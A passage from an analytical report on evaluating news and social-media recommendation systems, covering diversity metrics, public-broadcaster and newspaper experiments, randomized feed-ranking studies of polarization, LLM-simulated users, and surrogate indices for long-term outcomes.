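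Using the supply as the reference also misses imbalance in the supply itself. If the newspaper had published only articles in favour of the lane, every possible list would match the supply perfectly. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest comparing with an external reference, such as other publishers' output or official figures on political parties. Someone must still judge which reference is appropriate, since one based on parties' seats would exclude a movement that has yet to win any.

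### Noisy labels

These calculations assume that someone has correctly labelled every article. In the extended version of the *RADio* paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) tested the measures on data from a million users of Microsoft's MSN News. They compared four neural-network recommenders with a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. Intra-list diversity was nearly the same for all four recommenders, at 0.984 to 0.990. Calibration, which used topic labels supplied by MSN, clearly distinguished the four recommenders, which follow a reader's history, from the random selection, which ignores it. The recommenders scored about 0.57 to 0.58 and the random selection 0.66.

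Other labels were much cruder. The researchers identified viewpoints by the politicians and parties an article named, so an article attacking a party still counted towards that party's presence. They counted a person as a minority voice if their software couldn't link the name to a Wikipedia page, which would include an unknown businessman from the majority and exclude a famous politician from a minority. They call this method "largely oversimplified" and had no correct labels to check it against. The representation score measures distance from the supply, so the random selection should have scored low, but it scored 0.26, about twice as much as any of the neural networks.

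Even with good labels, the calibration score depends on how narrowly topics are defined. When the researchers replaced broad topics such as sport with narrower ones such as baseball, the typical score rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8, although the recommendations were the same. Two publishers can therefore compare scores only if they divide the news into topics in the same way.

### How public broadcasters measure their mandate

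Public broadcasters have a legal duty to serve all members of society instead of a profit target, so they need some way to tell whether their recommendations do that. ARD, the largest public broadcaster in Germany, has published an unusually full account. Its video platform, ARD Mediathek, reaches about 2.7 million people a day. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, describe three "public value metrics":

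- Coverage is the share of available programmes that the system recommends to at least one person.
- Diversity is the average difference between the descriptions of the programmes in a list. (The paper's definition mentions similarity, but its results only make sense if a higher score means more difference.)
- Popularity bias is the share of recommendations that come from the most popular 2% of programmes.

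In spring 2025, ARD randomly divided 109,318 registered users into five groups for two weeks. Three groups, each with 30% of users, received personal recommendations from different algorithms. The other two groups had 5% of users each. One received programmes from a fixed list chosen by editors, and the other received programmes picked at random. ARD recorded how often people clicked and how much of a programme they played.

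| Recommendations | Clicks | Share played | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Similar programmes | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

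The simplest personalised method, which looks for programmes similar to those a person has watched, performed best. Its lead in clicks over the other two could be chance, but its lead in the share played was statistically significant. It also had the highest coverage and lowest popularity bias of the three, though the lowest diversity. Tests on past data had favoured the neural network, which took almost four hours to train, compared with 14 minutes for the simplest method. ARD had expected to lose some engagement by promoting public value, but found no such trade-off on two of its three public-value metrics.

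The metrics are less convincing as measures of the mandate. Random selection has the best score on all three, and the editors' list has the worst on two. The editors' list scores poorly partly because a short list that never changes can't cover much of the catalogue. Still, few people would conclude that a broadcaster serves the public best by choosing programmes at random. A programme shown once adds as much to coverage as one shown 100,000 times, and none of the three metrics depends on whether a programme informs anyone or whose views it presents.

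Other broadcasters rely on human judgement. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) reports that the Dutch broadcaster NPO uses an app to ask thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and factors their answers into its recommendations. At Swedish Radio, journalists label their own stories by whether they meet public-service goals. Both methods measure the public-service mandate more directly than coverage does, but NPO surveys only people who chose to watch, and the Swedish journalists are assessing their own stories.

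Meese and Herbertson propose asking a representative sample of Australians to rate news articles for both personal and public interest, including articles they would never have opened. A model would then predict ratings for other articles from features of their headlines, such as how famous the people mentioned are and how emotional and surprising the wording is. Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they published the plan. Headline features mostly describe how an article attracts attention, so they may be a poor guide to its importance.

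### Measuring for several groups at once

ARD's coverage metric makes more sense as a measure of fairness to programme makers. A viewer who sees ten recommendations can't tell whether the rest of the catalogue is ever recommended, but this matters a good deal to the people who made those programmes. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) argue in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that evaluators should identify every group a recommender affects, ask what each group values, and choose measures for each.

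In one example of a music service, songwriters want recognition, which an evaluator can measure by how often playlists include their songs. Listeners want enjoyment and personal development, so the evaluator looks at their ratings and at what they learn about music. Concert venues depend on listeners' choices and can count the tickets they sell. These goals can conflict, for instance if the service earns more by promoting stars while unknown artists need an audience. Measuring all of these goals is hard in practice, mainly because most recommendation datasets contain almost nothing about anyone except the users.

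Staff at one company can also want different things from a recommender. *It's (not) all about that CTR* (2024) draws on 11 interviews with professionals at two commercial news publishers. Their priorities ranged from reaching readers to turning them into subscribers and keeping them, depending on whether they were thinking about journalism, business or technology. In practice, the publishers often judged their recommenders only by short-term numbers such as the click-through rate, the share of displayed articles that people click. ARD also uses that rate, but reports it beside its public value metrics.

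### From what people see to what they read

Aftenposten, a commercial Norwegian newspaper whose stated aim is to strengthen democracy, lets editors choose the first four articles on its front page and a few others, while software ranks most of the rest. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports a 34-day experiment with about 58,000 subscribers. For half of them, a prediction of personal interest made up 20% of each article's score. The other 80% came from popularity, past click rates, and a mix of recency and the news value journalists assigned.

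The click-through rate rose from 52% to 60%, mostly because people scrolled past fewer articles. The researchers measured diversity with the Gini index, which is 0 if every section of the paper has an equal share and approaches 1 if one section has everything. It fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for the articles people saw, but only from 0.552 to 0.542 for the articles they clicked. By this measure, the variety of what people clicked increased less than a third as much as the variety of what they saw.

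The index also doesn't show which sections gained. When sections are ranked by how often people saw the articles that the software placed, debate rose from eighth to sixth, news about Oslo fell from third to eighth, and politics dropped out of the top ten while football entered it. Holzleitner and colleagues count the lower index as a gain for journalistic values, which is right if equal shares for all sections are the ideal. An Oslo editor with a participatory view of democracy would probably disagree. These figures leave out the editors' own choices, which may have made up for some of the lost exposure to Oslo news and politics.

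Users are less receptive to stronger forms of diversity. ARD's random selection had the greatest variety, but people clicked on it only about a quarter as often as on the best personal recommendations. Meese and Herbertson cite a test of two of the five measures, activation and alternative voices, in which some versions had little effect on users. The researchers who ran it found "limited appetite for extreme versions of news recommenders" based on critical theory. A publisher that wants to know how well it informs people should therefore calculate diversity scores for the articles people click as well as those it displays. These scores can't show what readers learned, so researchers have to test that directly, for example by adding news to people's feeds and questioning them afterwards.

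## Testing rankings against social outcomes

Researchers can measure how a ranking affects people's knowledge or attitudes by randomly assigning people to different rankings and surveying them before and after. Companies test their own changes in much the same way, but they count clicks and visits instead of asking people about politics or the news.

Researchers mostly measure attitudes with a feeling thermometer. People rate their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and often rate supporters of their own party too. The gap between the two ratings is the usual measure of affective polarization. In the largest of the recent American experiments, the gap averaged 40 degrees, with a standard deviation of 35.

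Attitudes also change for reasons unrelated to feeds, so researchers compare how much each group has changed. Suppose the gap grows during an election campaign from 40 to 44 degrees among people with the ordinary feed, but only from 40 to 42 among people with a new ranking. Both groups have become more polarized, but the estimated effect of the new ranking is a reduction of 2 degrees.

### Changing a feed from outside

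Researchers used to need a platform's help to change its ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, avoided this by giving participants a browser extension. When someone opened X's "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server, where a language model scored them. The server then returned them in a new order. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook and Reddit and made it possible to add and remove posts. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that any delay affected every group equally.

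A browser extension doesn't work in phone apps, where most people do most of their scrolling. It also receives only the posts the platform has already selected, so researchers who want to promote other posts have to find them elsewhere. Piccardi and colleagues took these posts from other participants' feeds, while Stray and colleagues collected them from lists of news outlets, politicians and other accounts.

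Researchers can run some experiments without a browser extension. They can pay people to keep using one of a platform's own settings, or they can build feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders do so.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to change what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. In separate experiments, they put posts in chronological order, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

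The chronological feed cut time on Facebook by a fifth, so the treatments were strong enough to change behavior. The results are therefore fair evidence that such changes, made for a small share of users over about three months, have little effect on how people feel about the two parties.

These results are weaker evidence about ranking in general. Piccardi and colleagues think the changes tested were too diffuse. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and brings in others, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources loses friendly posts along with angry ones. On this view, researchers who suspect that hostile posts cause polarization should change the number of hostile posts and as little else as possible.

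### Fewer and more hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran their test in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American X users, all Democrats or Republicans. A language model checked each political post for the same eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

After three days with unaltered feeds, the researchers ran two parallel seven-day experiments. In one, they moved the hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants, who then saw 91% fewer such posts than the control group. In the other, they added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

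People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Either effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. But the two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which makes luck a less likely explanation. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so it's unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

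However, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect on people's feelings as a 91% decrease, which is hard to explain if the effect is proportional to exposure. The experiment was also short. Anger and sadness changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100 in surveys placed within the feed, but the final survey found no lasting difference in emotions. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day.

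The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent. They compared the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility in the United States. They asked only about warmth toward the other party, so they did not measure the usual gap between that and warmth toward one's own party.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Another possible reason for the null results of 2020 is that people who switch to a chronological feed keep the accounts they follow, many of which they may have found through the algorithm.

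*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned American X users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment measured the effect of turning the algorithm on for them and off for the rest.

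Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views about policy and current events. People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of these views.

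The accounts people followed could explain the difference. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still follow these accounts. Most Facebook users in 2020 had been reading ranked feeds for years, so an experiment that only switched the ranking off could have shown no effect even if the ranking had changed their views earlier.

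The comparison between "on" and "off" isn't itself randomized, because people had chosen their original setting. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and more likely to have been to college. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

Neither switch had any measurable effect on affective polarization. Researchers who measured only the thermometer gap would therefore have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effects. The public has an interest in knowing that a company's default setting can change opinions about a war or a criminal investigation, even though a shift to the right isn't good or bad for democracy in itself.

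### Perceptions of other people and accurate beliefs

Researchers can also ask whether a feed gives people a true picture of the world. This avoids some of the argument over which attitudes are healthy, because a belief about a fact can be right or wrong.

William Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Bluesky users for the eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. They assigned each person to a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a feed that gave less prominence to extreme users. The third feed demoted people who post very often and showed fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones.

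The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. People using the feed that limited extreme users judged this more accurately, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than people using the engagement-based feed did. But the feed limiting extreme users changed three things at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from demoting the most frequent posters. Bluesky's users also lean left, and many may have agreed with the outrage they saw.

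*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes a controlled online experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues measured beliefs about the world. First, 500 liberals and conservatives voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 1,000 other people stated their beliefs on the topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts either at random or by one of four measures based on the votes: total engagement, approval from the reader's own side, approval from both sides, or how much they expected a post to improve the accuracy of the group's judgements.

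Posts approved by the reader's own side produced the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated these feeds as more "insightful". Companies that measure informativeness by asking users could therefore be misled. Readers judged facts more accurately after seeing posts the researchers chose for accuracy than after seeing random posts or the most engaging ones. Posts approved by both sides brought liberals and conservatives closer together only in some cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, also reported only "partial support" for the researchers' hypotheses.

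*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) concludes that small changes to an algorithm can have large effects. That may be true when someone reads three posts about a topic and answers a question immediately afterwards. On a real feed, those posts would compete with hundreds of others, and the question might come months later.

### Five rankings on three platforms

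The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the most ambitious test of rankings on real feeds so far. Judges chose three rankings from proposals by other researchers, and the organisers added two that used Jigsaw's classifiers. Stray and colleagues compared the five with the platforms' ordinary rankings on the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 American adults between September 2024 and February 2025.

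The table shows the estimated effects. The middle columns are in SDs, and † marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experience | News knowledge | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put constructive posts and comments higher | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | +0.15 |
| The same, and put toxic or divisive ones lower | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.028 | +0.48† |
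| Replace the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that challenge stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.019 | +0.36† |
| Replace political posts with ones both parties are likely to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | −0.51† |
| Add posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.089 | +0.19 |

**Drop-out.** More than 255,000 people began the screening questionnaire, and about 17,100 installed the extension. Of these, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a first survey. The researchers received 5,700 responses to the survey held just before the election and 3,739 to the final survey, in January. They had hoped for about 15,000 participants, and for up to 80% of them to stay to the end.

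Losing so many people seems unlikely to have biased the comparison. It would have if the rankings had driven them away, for instance if one ranking annoyed the most partisan users. But feeds didn't change until at least two weeks after a person signed up, so nobody left in the first week because of a ranking. For every ranking, the share of people who answered a later survey was also within about 2 percentage points of the control group's. Drop-out does limit whom the results describe. People who keep an extension on their computer for months in return for about $10 are probably unusual, and 62% of this sample were Democrats or leaned that way.

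*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) lists ten primary outcomes: mental health, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, affective polarization, empathy with the other side, political knowledge, meaningful connections, experiences on the platforms, negative emotions, and social media use. The researchers registered their plan before changing any feeds, because measuring many outcomes and reporting only the ones that changed can make chance look like an effect. They later merged connections and experiences into one index, based on the Neely Center's questions, and dropped one measure of social media use because of a software fault.

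Even with a registered plan, ten tests give luck ten chances. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were unrelated, the probability of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by ten and accepts only results with a p-value below 0.005. The 0.027 SD fall in polarization across all five rankings had a p-value of about 0.02, so it would fail this test. The 0.038 SD fall in reported experience would pass. But four of the five rankings were meant to reduce polarization, and a reader who considers polarization the experiment's main question has less reason to apply the correction.

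**Pooling.** The team had also planned to combine the five groups and compare them with the control group. This gives a more precise estimate of whether rankings designed by informed researchers reduce polarization on average, but it doesn't show which ranking to use. The estimates for the five range from 0.011 to 0.044 SD, and the experiment was too small to distinguish them. All five are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but less so than the same result from five independent experiments, because every group was compared with the same control group.

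An effect of 0.027 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. On the thermometer, the gap shrank by 1.5 degrees, with an interval from a 3.0-degree fall to a 0.1-degree rise. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the feeds changed, the fall in polarization was 0.015 SD and no longer significant.

Stray and colleagues note that 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of the long-term increase in polarization in the United States. They also note that it is close to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, but the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap, while the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. One-off exercises, such as conversations or quizzes, reduce polarization by 5.4 degrees on average, but their effects may not last. By the last survey in the ranking experiment, people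 had spent three to four months with their new feeds, long enough for most of the novelty to wear off, but nobody has shown that the effect grows with time. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post announcing the results, therefore goes further than the experiment supports when it calls the effects of a change in ranking "permanent, and potentially compounding".

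**Time spent.** People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The extension recorded little use of each site, so these changes amount to about 7% of the time spent on Facebook and 11% on each of the other two. The researchers don't know why X differs. They conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one, even for its own business.

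The registered outcome was total time on all three platforms, which fell by 0.19 minutes a day. The drop isn't significant at the 5% level, so the result is consistent with the claim that reducing polarization needn't reduce engagement, but it is also consistent with a loss of almost 5%.

The separate figures for each platform are also a problem because they match the results for the two classifier-based rankings alone to within 0.001 minutes, whereas a simple average of all five rankings would be −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. This is probably because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are equally far into the experiment. The control group's time in the experiment is counted from early September, when the first two rankings began, so there are few control participants to compare with people in the three rankings that began in October. The polarization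 result comes from a different model and does agree with the average of all five.

Only the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes clearly worsened people's experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that new posts may have displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. Displacement can't explain much of the result for the ranking that added news, because it deleted nothing. That ranking reduced polarization as much as any other, but a company that judged it by user surveys might well have rejected it. Demoting toxic posts reduced polarization about as much without significantly worsening people's experience.

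News knowledge did not change, even among people who received extra news. People were shown five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and had to say which events had happened. Five questions give a rough score, and the result for the ranking that added news is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.22 SD to a gain of 0.04 SD. This rules out a large improvement in this kind of knowledge. But the headlines were about national and world events, so someone who had learned from the added posts how a new tax would affect them would not have scored higher for knowing it.

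### Whether a smaller gap means a healthier democracy

Much of the case for these rankings depends on affective polarization being harmful. Stray and colleagues cite research that links it to political intolerance, lower social trust, weaker support for democratic norms, belief in misinformation that favours one's own side, and difficulty compromising. They add that it can lead to violence.

Some scholars have found limited evidence that affective polarization weakens democratic norms or leads to violence. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood titled their 2023 paper "Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not". Hostile partisans may well be more willing to break democratic rules, but both attitudes could have another cause, such as a belief that the country is in danger. If so, making these partisans feel warmer towards their opponents would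 not change their respect for the rules.

The ranking experiments give the sceptics some support. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, support for partisan violence rose by a statistically insignificant 0.02 SD, and the interval excludes a fall of more than about 0.015 SD. Few participants may have supported violence to begin with, which would have left little room for a fall. Empathy with the other side didn't change either, but participants came to trust people in general slightly more, by 0.06 SD. In Jia and colleagues' earlier experiment, people became less hostile without becoming less willing to accept undemocratic practices.

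The gap is also an awkward measure because it can shrink in undesirable ways. It would be zero if everyone came to despise their own party as much as the other one. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people felt about 0.025 SD warmer towards the other side and 0.028 SD cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant by itself. People might cool towards their own party because they are judging it more independently or because they are disgusted with politics altogether.

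Hostility toward a party can be justified. When a party refuses to accept an election it has lost, voters who turn against it are arguably defending democracy, and a ranking that kept them friendly toward it would do harm. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting feelings about each party separately and asking directly about elections, violence and knowledge. The feeling thermometer is still useful for measuring how people feel about one another, which matters to people whose neighbours vote differently.

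### Effects that spread beyond the participants

These experiments, like the older tests of chronological feeds, changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they capture almost nothing of how friends and authors would respond if a company changed the ranking for everyone.

Stray and colleagues expect the full effect to be larger than the one they measured. They cite evidence that less polarized people like and share less polarizing posts, and they think journalists and politicians would change their style to suit the ranking. The second expectation is reasonable, because writers adapted to Facebook's ranking in 2018. But writers adapt to the score, and a polite tone may raise it more than a willingness to compromise does. The benefit could then shrink as writers learn what raises the score.

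Phone use is another reason to expect a larger effect. The extension recorded about 8.5 minutes a day of active use across the three sites, but just over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so the extension probably left most of what they saw unchanged. Scaling up the results in proportion would be rash, though, because in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments a small increase in hostile posts had as much effect as a large decrease.

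Some outcomes are properties of a population rather than of individuals. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, studied one such outcome, segregation, meaning how far the audiences of news outlets and politicians form separate camps. They built a mathematical model of what users see and retweet, and fitted it to the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In their simulations, giving everyone a chronological feed reduced segregation in every month and spread each user's attention across more accounts, while engagement fell modestly. Surveys of individuals in 2020 could have missed such a change even if it had happened.

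The model estimates segregation only roughly. Its monthly estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the real figures, compared with about 0.85 for engagement and for the spread of attention. The model also holds the posts of politicians and news outlets fixed, so it includes interactions among users but not changes in what those authors post.

A platform could test collective effects more directly by changing the ranking for whole towns or groups of friends, so that people who read one another's posts mostly share a ranking. But it would have far fewer groups than users to compare, and national politicians would still write for people in all the groups.

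### Simulated users

Experiments on this scale are expensive. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, recruitment alone cost over $400,000. This expense is one reason some researchers have begun testing rankings on language models that simulate users.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) created 15,000 agents with GPT-4o-mini and gave each an age, gender and level of education. In each of 20 rounds, an agent received a feed of 40 real tweets and decided what to like, repost or comment on and whom to follow. They kept the 13,835 agents that took any action, and compared an ordinary feed with feeds that promoted news in several ways.

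| Feed | Share of agents' actions that involved news |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two added, under the names of celebrities | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 40.8% |

Simply adding news had an effect in the same direction as in an earlier experiment on people, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. Li and colleagues had no experiment on people to compare with their largest effect, which came from moving news to the top. It is hard to believe that real users would give two-fifths of their likes and comments to two posts out of 40. The agents also processed each feed all at once, whereas people see the top posts first and may stop scrolling before they reach the rest, so the agents' response to the order of posts is a doubtful substitute for people's.

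Pisani and colleagues cite evidence that language models predict the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human forecasters, but overestimate the size of the effects. Li and colleagues add that simulated answers can vary less than real people's and can change when researchers repeat a test. They recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people. That limit seems sensible when the effects on real attitudes are around 0.03 standard deviations.

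Simulations are least useful for studying what people learn. Li and colleagues measured whether agents engaged with news but not whether they learned from it, and a language model has already been trained on a lot of information that a voter might first read in a feed.

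## Choosing a fast proxy for a slow outcome

A company that wants its ranking to inform voters or make them less hostile would ideally measure knowledge and hostility every time it tests a change. In practice, that would take too many people and too much time. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the number of people an experiment needs in each of its two groups is

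n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where *d* is the size of the effect in SDs, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The experiments on polarization found effects of around 0.03 SD. With *d* = 0.03, *n* is about 17,400, and an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

Researchers can reduce this number by asking people the same questions before the experiment. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, researchers need only 1 − *r*² times as many people, or about 6,300 per group when *r* = 0.8. But only about 40% of participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge answered the final survey, and at that rate a company would have to start with almost 16,000 people per group.

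It would also have to do this for thousands of changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, estimates that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. At 17,400 people per group, 10,000 experiments would need almost 350 million completed surveys if each had its own respondents. One person can take part in many experiments at once, which would reduce the total. But attitudes would still take months to change, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

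### When short tests mislead

Companies therefore decide most launches on proxies that respond within days, and these can improve when the product gets worse. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in one experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad. Bing's executives had set goals for its share of all queries and for revenue per search, so the bug appeared to be a large improvement by the company's own main measures.

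Kohavi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The design of an experiment fixes the number of users, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. Queries per session should fall, provided that people still find their answers. Sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back, and Bing made sessions per user a key part of its launch metric. Suppose someone normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. Bad results might raise the total to 10 × 2.2 = 22 at first, but if the person later returns only 8 times a month, it falls to 8 × 2.2 = 17.6. When Bing made its results worse on purpose as a test, users spent more effort refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

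Feeds can behave in the same way. The Facebook users with fewer quality scores in their ranking were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks but higher than in the holdout group by three months. When Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year.

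Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought such reversals were rare, and that published work exaggerates them because they make good stories. Microsoft's researchers once looked for an experiment in which a significant effect had become a significant effect in the opposite direction, and found none. But participants also identified reversals as more common when changes involve content quality and relevance, aggressive charging in games, or pricing. Changes meant to serve the public interest very often alter content quality, so the overall rarity of reversals is least reassuring for them. Companies also tend to stop tests that start badly, so a change like YouTube's may never be tested for the three months it needs.

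Even an effect in the right direction may be too small to detect early. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size along a simple exponential curve, the effect on day 14 is 28% of the final one, and detecting it takes about 13 times as many people as detecting the final effect.

### The surrogate index

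Instead of trusting one early number, a company can combine several into a forecast of the slow outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for experiments that have recorded only short-term results. It needs a second dataset, from other people, that contains both the same short-term results and the long-term outcome. The calculation then has three steps:

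1. In the second dataset, estimate how the short-term results predict the long-term outcome.
2. Use that relationship to predict the long-term outcome of each person in the experiment. The prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two groups.

For example, suppose a new ranking raises visits by 0.1 a week and saved posts by 0.2 a week. In the older data, each extra weekly visit goes with 15 more active days over the next six months, and each extra weekly saved post goes with 2 more. The estimated long-run effect is 0.1 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.9 active days.

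The key assumption is surrogacy, which means that once we know someone's short-term results and background, knowing which ranking they had doesn't help us predict their long-term outcome. In the example, two similar people with equal numbers of visits and saved posts must have the same prospects whichever feed they saw. The method also assumes comparability, meaning that short-term results predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets. We can't use the two datasets to check whether these assumptions hold, because neither contains both the ranking a person had and their long-term outcome.

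Athey and colleagues use advertisements to show how a fast proxy can mislead. If the older data come from informative advertisements, clicks will predict purchases. A forecast based on those data will then be too high for a clickbait advertisement, which gets many clicks but sells nothing. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

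They tested the method on nine years of data from a job-training programme in California. They treated one site, Riverside, as the experiment and used three other sites as the second dataset. The programme raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. Its effect over the first 18 months was 11.7 points, so assuming that the early effect would last would have given nearly twice the nine-year average. A surrogate index based on the same 18 months estimated that average at 6.1 points, but an index based on only the first three months estimated it at 1.1.

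The assumptions are particularly hard for platforms to meet. Visits, like comments, can predict retention without causing it, because people with plenty of free time visit often both now and later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such hidden causes make the index overestimate long-term effects, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is another attempt to correct for them. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, forecasts from ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Ranking changes are also usually permanent and keep affecting people after the test ends, so the first two weeks of results can't capture their whole effect.

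An index can still be useful for decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared results from the index at Netflix with results after two months. The two agreed about 95% of the time. Of the changes that passed on the index, 79% also passed at two months. Of all the changes that passed at two months, 65% had passed on the index. If the 95% refers to launch decisions, as Sigerson and colleagues describe it, these figures imply that only about a tenth of changes passed at two months. A rule that rejected every change would then have agreed with the two-month results about 90% of the time.

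### The surrogate paradox

A change that improves a proxy can make the outcome worse, even when improving the proxy improves the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a company uses the number of news articles people read as a proxy for how much they know about politics, and tests a new ranking on two kinds of user.

| | Well informed (70% of users) | Newcomers (30%) | Average |
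|---|---|---|---|
| Articles a month, old ranking | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Articles a month, new ranking | 20 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Points gained per extra article | 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Change in knowledge score | +1 | −5 | −0.8 |

The new ranking makes people read 5.5 more articles on average, and an extra article raises the average person's score by 0.37 points. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of about 2 points, but the average score falls by 0.8. The extra reading was done by people who already knew most of what they read, while the people who would have learned from it read less.

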